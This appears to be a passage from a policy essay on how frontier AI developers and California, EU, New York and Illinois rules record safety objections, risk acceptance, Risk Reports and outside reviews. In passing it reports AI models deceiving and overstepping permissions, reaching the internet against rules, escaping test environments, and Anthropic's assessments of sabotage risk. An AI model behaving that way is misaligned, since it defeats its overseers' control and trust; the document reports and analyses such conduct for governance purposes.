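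Even so, staff were unsure whether to stop the September run. On a plain reading, the August rule required them to stop it, because the model had reached the internet when it wasn't supposed to and nobody could have shown that the alert was false. Perhaps they doubted that the breach was serious enough for the rule to apply. The rule also addressed three teams, so perhaps nobody knew which one had the final say, and each waited for another to act.

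OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. It solves the mechanical part of the problem very well. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and in September the hesitation came before anyone had given one. The simplest remedy would be to name one person on each shift who can give the order without asking anyone, and to require a written reason from whoever lets a run continue after a serious alert.

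### What an outsider can establish

| Matter | What an outsider can establish | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to accept risk | The chief executive or a designee decides. The Safety Advisory Group advises, and the board can reverse the decision. | Who accepted the residual risk of GPT-6.2 Astra. |
| Critical standard for cybersecurity | OpenAI paused work and tightened security in August 2026. | Whether the new requirements are the standard that the 2025 framework called for, and who approved them. |
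| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI held it back after researchers raised concerns. Jain cited deception and overstepped permissions. | The test results, the limit that the model missed, who decided, and what would close the concerns. |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI disclosed its risk levels, its main safeguards and several regressions. | Why more frequent omissions were acceptable after deception had helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. |
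| SecureBio's finding | The dates, the rate of refusals before and after the fix, and the retest. | Who was responsible for the fix, what they changed, and who judged it sufficient. |
| Research runs | Three senior leaders approve training under the guidelines. Teams should pause a run if they can't rule out a serious breach. | Who has the final say when the teams are unsure or disagree. |

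## Anthropic's reporting policy and Risk Reports

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has public rules for two parts of a decision record. Its noncompliance policy sets out how staff can report possible breaches of the company's own safety rules. In its Risk Reports, published every few months, Anthropic explains what risks its models pose and why it thinks they are worth taking. Both depend on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

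One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), has a part in almost everything that follows. The RSO oversees the policy, interprets it where the wording is unclear, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives reports that the company has broken its rules.

### How staff report a broken rule

Anthropic revised its noncompliance policy in February 2026. An employee who suspects a violation can first discuss it informally, but the concern doesn't count as a report until someone submits it through one of two formal channels. A case manager then tracks the report until it is closed. The RSO investigates by default, though the policy provides alternatives.

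Alternatives to reporting to the RSO matter because the RSO may have approved the decision an employee is complaining about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says staff must also be able to report to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Staff can report anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

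Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, correct any violation it confirms, and document the report and its findings. Every quarter it updates the board on all reports, substantiated or not, so an investigator can't keep a complaint from the board by finding it unsubstantiated. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. It may also tell the public, but doesn't have to.

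The February revision replaced a version from December 2025. According to Anthropic's changelog, it expanded the reporting channels, introduced the informal route and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, had pointed out that the published policy covered only breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handled other misconduct and breaches of the law under separate policies that were not yet public. AIWI also thought that research partners and organisations that evaluate the models could probably use the channel, which would help an outside tester whose warning had led to no action.

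The informal route lets people check that they have understood a rule before they set off an investigation. But a worried employee can also raise a real violation this way, receive a reassuring answer and leave no report behind. A warning about sycophancy from OpenAI's testers may have been lost in much the same way. Anthropic could keep the benefit and avoid most of the problem by logging the date and subject of each conversation, without the employee's name.

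### A skipped test and a dangerous model

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic discovers that a team never ran an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) on one of the models covered by a Risk Report. The RSP requires capability and alignment evaluations for every such model, so she can cite that requirement in a report. After she submits it, the case manager opens a case, and the investigator checks whether the team ran the evaluation. If it didn't, it can do so then. The board will hear about the report within a few months, or promptly if the omission created a material risk.

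Her colleague has read all the test results and agrees that the team followed every rule, but he thinks the model is too deceptive to release. A channel designed for reporting violations can't resolve that disagreement, so his complaint would probably reach the board only as an unsubstantiated report in the quarterly update.

The best place for his objection is the internal feedback on the next Risk Report. Anthropic promises to ask staff for comprehensive criticism of each draft, including weaknesses in its methods and gaps in its analysis. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the RSO before they approve the report, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. His objection would therefore reach the people entitled to accept the risk, an assurance that the OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring did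 not have.

But the RSP doesn't require anyone to answer him. It requires no numbered entry, owner or closing decision for a piece of feedback, and says only that Anthropic "may" use the feedback to improve the report. And because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, the model he is worried about might come out long before the next draft.

The employee could go public. The RSP says that Anthropic will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. This protection is valuable, but he would still have to keep the company's confidential information to himself, and employees shouldn't need to talk to a newspaper to get an answer from their own company.

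Anthropic could fix this with fairly little effort by letting staff submit objections to a risk through the existing channels and sending them to someone authorized to judge the risk. It already has a case manager who tracks reports to closure, but this tracking currently covers the engineer's report of a skipped test and not her colleague's objection that a model is dangerous.

### What a Risk Report contains

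A Risk Report must describe how Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, and the safeguards in place and how well they work. For each threat, it must assess what the RSP calls "leftover risk" (residual risk). It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A system card normally omits that explanation, and OpenAI's published frameworks don't require anything quite like it.

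Each report covers all of the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if their risks from misalignment in sensitive settings or from automating research are significantly greater than those of any model in an earlier report. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This addresses part of the problem with models that never reach the public, because staff can't keep such a model out of the report by cancelling its launch.

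Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so the analysis can appear after the company has started using the model. In the next Risk Report, the company must review its decisions to use such models internally, describe how it made them and assess whether they still appear reasonable. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from those described in the previous report.

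One of the policy's best features is that it requires Anthropic to ask whether what it has learned since an earlier decision undermines that decision. NASA's reviewers, by contrast, treated one acceptance of O-ring damage as a reason for the next.

Internal experts write the Risk Report, staff and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and the RSO approve it. Those two also make the "ultimate determination" on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision only afterwards.

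The exception is a decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors. Anthropic might conclude that AI models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but that going ahead adds little because other companies' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. The rule makes sense because almost any company could use the same argument to justify almost any release. Outsiders also know which bodies must have accepted the risk, although the report might still omit how individual members voted or what they said.

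### Redactions and outside review

The public sees a redacted report. Anthropic may remove information for reasons including complying with the law, protecting trade secrets or privacy, and avoiding helping attackers. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to the unredacted report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive it. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic has a reasonable security argument for this as it grows, but those employees are also a check on the company, because the RSP relies on them to object if Anthropic redacts too much from the public version.

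Outside review is required only when a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The public version must also omit so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge whether the report's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the Trust can each decide that this second condition applies.

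Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, made the Trust less dependent on management in three ways. The Trust can request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if neither condition is met. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, and it must brief the Trust regularly. These powers only have an effect if the Trust uses them. Thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should do so next time.

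The reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They examine the reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic can't restrict what they publish, except for confidential information.

The weak point of the outside review is that it starts after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. Anthropic then sends the report to the board and the Trust, sends it to the reviewers within a week of that, and asks for their comments within 30 days. A reviewer may find a serious flaw in a decision that the company has already made. Anthropic says it will try to hold the outside review before the board's and may later require this. The RSP also doesn't say who must answer the reviewers, so a published criticism can stay open indefinitely, much like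 the colleague's objection.

### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of the RSP and disclosed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy without first updating the policy, though the policy was ambiguous on this point. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish a safety margin the policy called for.

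Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for the three-day delay. The third lapse could be more serious, because a badly run test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought this was unlikely and began tracking such gaps.

Anthropic dealt with the other three at least partly by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. There were good reasons for some of this. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. But when a company closes a breach by relaxing the rule, the record should keep the breach and the change together, or later readers will think the company always met its requirements.

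The August 2026 Risk Report described a more serious lapse. Anthropic had been paying contractors to have people rate its models' answers, and part of this traffic didn't pass through the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an article from the Argentine news site San Juan 8, says the filters were off for this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with the models.

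Anthropic ran the material through a new check, which flagged 1,197 conversations. Staff read the external ones that were not deliberate tests of the company's defences and found no clearly worrying case in which a model had given somebody significant help towards a chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk, because a safeguard it had believed was active had been off for months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described this as a downgrade of the company's February verdict.

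Anthropic deserves credit for the follow-up. It looked for actual harm, published what it found and changed its conclusion even though the search had turned up little. But the February Risk Report came out while the filters were off for some traffic, so the people who approved it were relying on incomplete protection. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports dealt with sabotage and automated research rather than biology, and might not have caught the problem anyway. A reviewer who checks only whether an argument makes sense will accept the statement that a filter is on. Verifying that statement requires sending a forbidden request through each route to see whether the filter blocks it.

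The lapse also shows why the noncompliance channel can't be the only way to find violations. An employee can report a missing filter only if she knows it is missing. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer might find an overdue report or a missing approval, but by design doesn't judge whether the company made good decisions.

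### The first sabotage report and its reviewers

In 2025, before version 3 required this kind of report, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It examined whether the models might act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. A model used inside an AI company could, for example, tamper with the research meant to test its successor. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no coherent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage unnoticed.

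Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, and METR each reviewed the pilot over several rounds of revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. Both teams endorsed the company's view of how large the risk was, but they had doubts about particular arguments and the quality of some of the evidence. Anthropic published both reviews.

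Anthropic voluntarily published the internal review, which was unusual. It showed readers that people inside Anthropic had accepted the conclusion without accepting every step of the argument. Both teams agreed with the main finding, which made the review easier to publish. A harder test will be whether Anthropic publishes an internal review that concludes a model is too dangerous.

Anthropic extended the practice in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its rules at the time required a fuller argument about misalignment once a model could automate a certain level of AI research. The company decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. So it published a sabotage report anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. This is sensible when nobody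 can tell whether a requirement applies, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary work.

METR reviewed two versions of that report, from 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can see how an objection changed the document. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

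### METR disagrees about automated research

The next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the first under version 3, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research in any field. METR again wrote two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. When METR (2026) published them in May, it recommended that readers start with the original review. Even the updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

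METR criticized the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. But a Risk Report is meant to give reasons. If a well-informed reviewer with access to private material finds those reasons inadequate, the company should supply better ones or explain why the reviewer is wrong. A complete record would link METR's finding to the company's response.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI "dramatically" accelerates progress. The second test requires that Anthropic see or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they did before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

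Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since introducing it in version 3.0. The April revision clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the output of each researcher. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process, and steady progress could continue at the same rate. That reasoning is defensible, but the July change also removed one route to crossing the threshold a week before 15 July, the date on which the August Risk Report was based.

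The August report concluded that Anthropic had not reached the threshold. The company had meanwhile invited METR to look at internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and to interview its researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading of METR's findings and the RSP, it looked as though the threshold had been crossed.

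In an accompanying study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The central estimate is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, but the range is wide enough that a careful person could have concluded either that the threshold had been reached or that it had not.

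Five days later Anthropic told investors that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In an earlier filing, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was now met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't think that model met the threshold but was uncertain.

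Zinner is right that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the company's pace of research. But together they make it unclear whether outside review is now required. It is required when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic may have crossed the threshold without having such a model. Under the RSP, the RSO makes judgement calls about the policy's meaning. The Trust could settle the practical question by requesting a review of the next report, which is due by about mid-February 2027.

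The order of events is consistent with METR's objection having changed Anthropic's mind, but the earlier filing suggests that the company was already close to the same conclusion. Dated internal entries would show whether anyone at Anthropic had to respond to METR before the determination and what they said.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced it. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers know that important findings are missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining exactly what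 was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and helped others go faster.

The second reason is strong because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger METR was warning about. It justifies withholding the methods from the public, but not from a second qualified reviewer, who could tell everyone else whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence.

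### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped this as an unconditional promise.

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer, and it can control only one. It says that if it stopped while companies with weaker safeguards carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but wanted to prepare for it. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also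 blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. The first promise may rarely apply because several companies are close together at the frontier, and the second depends on evidence that competitors have little reason to share.

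In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust such promises in future. He gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance. He also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the new approach, thought specific commitments had been a mistake from the beginning. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3 in a list of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its stated concern about safety. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that chief executive Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

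Revising a policy openly is different from violating it, as defenders of the change point out, and the board must approve revisions after consulting the Trust. But a commitment that a company can revise when it becomes inconvenient provides much less assurance than its wording suggests. The argument about competitors is also one that every developer can make about the others.

The change to the RSP also gave employees less to report as noncompliance, in the same month that the noncompliance policy added reporting channels. Under the old rule, the worried colleague could have argued that Anthropic was deploying a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which would have been a potential violation. Management might have answered that it had judged the safeguards adequate, but he would have had a rule to cite, and if he was right, the company would have needed a waiver to go ahead. Version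 3 replaced much of that rule with a duty to analyse the risk and explain the decision. If the analysis is honest and the right people approve it, Anthropic can go ahead with a high risk without violating anything.

Version 3 calls for much better explanations than its predecessor did, and those explanations have already revealed a missing safeguard and a disagreement with METR. But outsiders no longer have a fixed standard for judging the explanations. Anthropic could restore part of that standard by stating, before each major training run, what result would make it wait. It could do this without promising to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

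Anthropic can still delay training voluntarily, and did so in November, when it postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei explained that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. If the safety work isn't finished in January, the chief executive and the RSO will have to decide whether to wait longer, and staff who disagree with them will probably have no rule violation to report.

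## What California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require to be recorded

California's law and a European code of practice already require the largest AI developers to write down parts of a decision record. Neither requires a company to keep a staff objection beside the decision that overruled it, and New York and Illinois have no known duty of this kind. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. California's law also gives some employees of AI companies a channel for reporting both violations and dangers that break no rule.

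### California: dangers as well as violations

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must let certain employees report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that it has violated the law's transparency rules, or that its activities present "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,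 or escaping the control of its developer or user.

An Anthropic employee who thinks a model is too deceptive to release could use this channel if he believes the deception might lead to such a disaster. Anthropic's noncompliance policy covers only breaches of the company's own safety policy, so Anthropic has to meet this duty another way.

Every month, the company must tell the person who made a report how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had held qualifying jobs and used such a channel, OpenAI would have had to update them every month and share their report and its responses with its directors.

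But the channel is only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so outside testers can't use it. OpenAI's Model Behavior team probably couldn't have used it either, and a warning about flattery is very unlikely to have met the definition of a catastrophic risk. The law also sets no criteria for ending an investigation and no period for keeping the reports.

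SB 53 separately bans retaliation against these employees. It protects them when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar job who has the power to investigate, so an email to a boss can count as a protected report. The employee needs "reasonable cause" for her belief, which is harder to show than good faith. If she sues, she must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

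A company must publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The second is a transparency report, due by the time a model is released, which summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The company doesn't have to name the person who accepted the remaining risk in either document.

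The state also receives documents that the public can't request. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries cover even models that are never released publicly. Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident meet that definition only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe occurs, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify unless the models had deceived their developer to get around its controls.

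A company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. These penalties don't cover failing to run the anonymous channel properly, so an employee would have to rely mainly on other remedies, such as a lawsuit.

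If a company promised in its framework to answer every safety objection in writing, the state could penalize it for breaking that promise. But a cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company not to make the promise.

### The European Union: written reasons for going ahead

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers that such models can create. The act states these duties in general terms, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) spell them out in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

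The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying the Code includes measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still obey the act and show its compliance another way.

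Under the Code, a company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves or a safeguard fails. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or hold back the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

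This is a real release gate, and it also covers training and internal use. But the company sets the criteria, so a company with lax tiers can follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model.

The company sets out its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how the company decided to go ahead, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company should send the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still give its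 reasons for going ahead by the original deadline.

The EU's report is the closest any of the four regimes comes to a written risk acceptance. The company must update it if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, and generally every six months for its most capable models, which partly serves as an expiry date. But the report doesn't have to name the person who made the decision. A company could write that "leadership approved the release after reviewing the evidence", and the AI Office would have to ask who had approved it and whether anyone had objected.

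Under the Code, a company must include in its file any available reports from the independent evaluators it used, as far as confidentiality allows. If SecureBio had told OpenAI not to release a model, its report would normally belong in the file, but there is no such guarantee for an employee who raised the same objection. The Code lists "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions" and acting on internal reports as signs of a healthy risk culture, but these are examples, and companies don't have to document them.

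The Code is more specific about responsibility. A company can comply by making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks, and having another executive, who runs neither, monitor how they do it. It would also have a board committee or independent body oversee the process, and someone else check whether it works. This arrangement makes an executive responsible for each type of risk but doesn't assign anyone to a particular tester's objection, though the executive for that type of risk would be the obvious choice.

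### Ten years for tests, no stated period for decisions

Companies that have signed the Code must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must keep incident records for at least five years. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but the Code doesn't state how long they must keep these records. The records don't have to be in one place, since the company may compile them when the AI Office asks.

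That flexibility saves work, but it could defeat the purpose. If OpenAI had to reconstruct the sycophancy decision from old Slack messages, the result would depend on which messages survived and who was looking for them. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about incidents is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns that something went wrong, so they want companies to track it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to objections, which are also easiest to record before anyone knows the outcome.

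The Code's incident rules cover more than California's. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was injured. It must later supply a root-cause analysis, including any safeguard failures. An employee's earlier warning might well belong in that analysis, but the Code doesn't explicitly require it.

### How Europe has used its new powers

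The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers when those are not enough.

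The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the questions were about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their models' escapes from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

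Both companies had replied by 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans formal investigations but may not open them until January 2027. The published questions are about incidents and safeguards. Nobody has reported that the Commission asked for staff objections made before the incidents, although its power to demand documents seems broad enough to cover them.

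It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies to testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, an employee who objects to an unsafe test may get little help from the act until the test has gone wrong. Companies that signed the Code committed to managing risks during development, but the Code alone doesn't give the Commission power to fine them.

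### New York: a rewritten law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, before the act took effect, she signed an amendment that brought it much closer to California's law.

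The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Under such a rule, a tester who objected to a filter could be confident that her results would be kept after the launch. The March amendment may have changed or removed this rule, so it needs to be checked against the amended text.

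New York's final RAISE Act requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and, according to Davis Polk, share enforcement with the attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The office can also write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If this power covers internal records, New York could require better ones without passing another law.

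### Illinois: an auditor from outside

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires audits that California and New York do not. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it complies with its own framework. Latham & Watkins reports a revenue threshold of $500 million, maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and enforcement only by the attorney general.

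Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees will have confidential channels for raising safety concerns. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026).

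According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to state officials. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping the results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026).

An audit could catch a skipped test or a missing approval that nobody inside the company reported. But the auditor checks the company against its own framework. If the company promised a safety review before release, the auditor can check that it took place, but a company that ignored dissenting staff could still pass if it never promised to answer them. California legislators have also worked on rules for auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let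 the state designate private bodies to certify models.

### One objection under four regimes

Suppose the tester from the invented case works for a large company covered by all four regimes. She objects three weeks before the release, and the chief scientist later accepts the risk from the 2% of split-up requests that still get past the filter.

In California, the tester almost certainly counts as a covered employee, and she could use the anonymous channel if she believes the danger is serious enough. But the company could wait a month before sending her an update, and the model would already be out by then. The directors might not see her report until two months after that. If she instead writes to the filter team, as most testers would, the law doesn't require the company to log her objection.

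In Europe, the company would have to explain to the AI Office why it went ahead, and report the filter's limits and the test results that matter for understanding the risk. The report should therefore include the 2% failure rate, but it need not mention her view that the company should have waited.

| Step | California | EU Code | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Only if she uses the anonymous channel. | Her test results, but not necessarily her objection. | No known duty. | Probably only if she uses the confidential channel. |
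| Assignment to a risk owner | No named owner for her report. | An executive for the type of risk, but not for her objection. | No known duty. | No known duty. |
| Remediation | Actions taken on a report made through the channel. | Safeguards, their limits and the relevant test results. | Possibly test records, if the 2025 rule survived. | Whatever the framework promises. |
| Statement of residual risk | A summary of the risk assessment. | An estimate of the risk with safeguards in place, and the safety margin. | Probably a summary, as in California. | A summary of the risk assessment. |
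| Acceptance or refusal | The general process, but no signed decision. | The reasons, conditions and process, but not necessarily a name. | No known duty beyond the framework. | No known duty beyond the framework. |
| Closure | No criteria or closing decision. | Updates to the Model Report, but no closing decision on her objection. | No known duty. | No known duty. |

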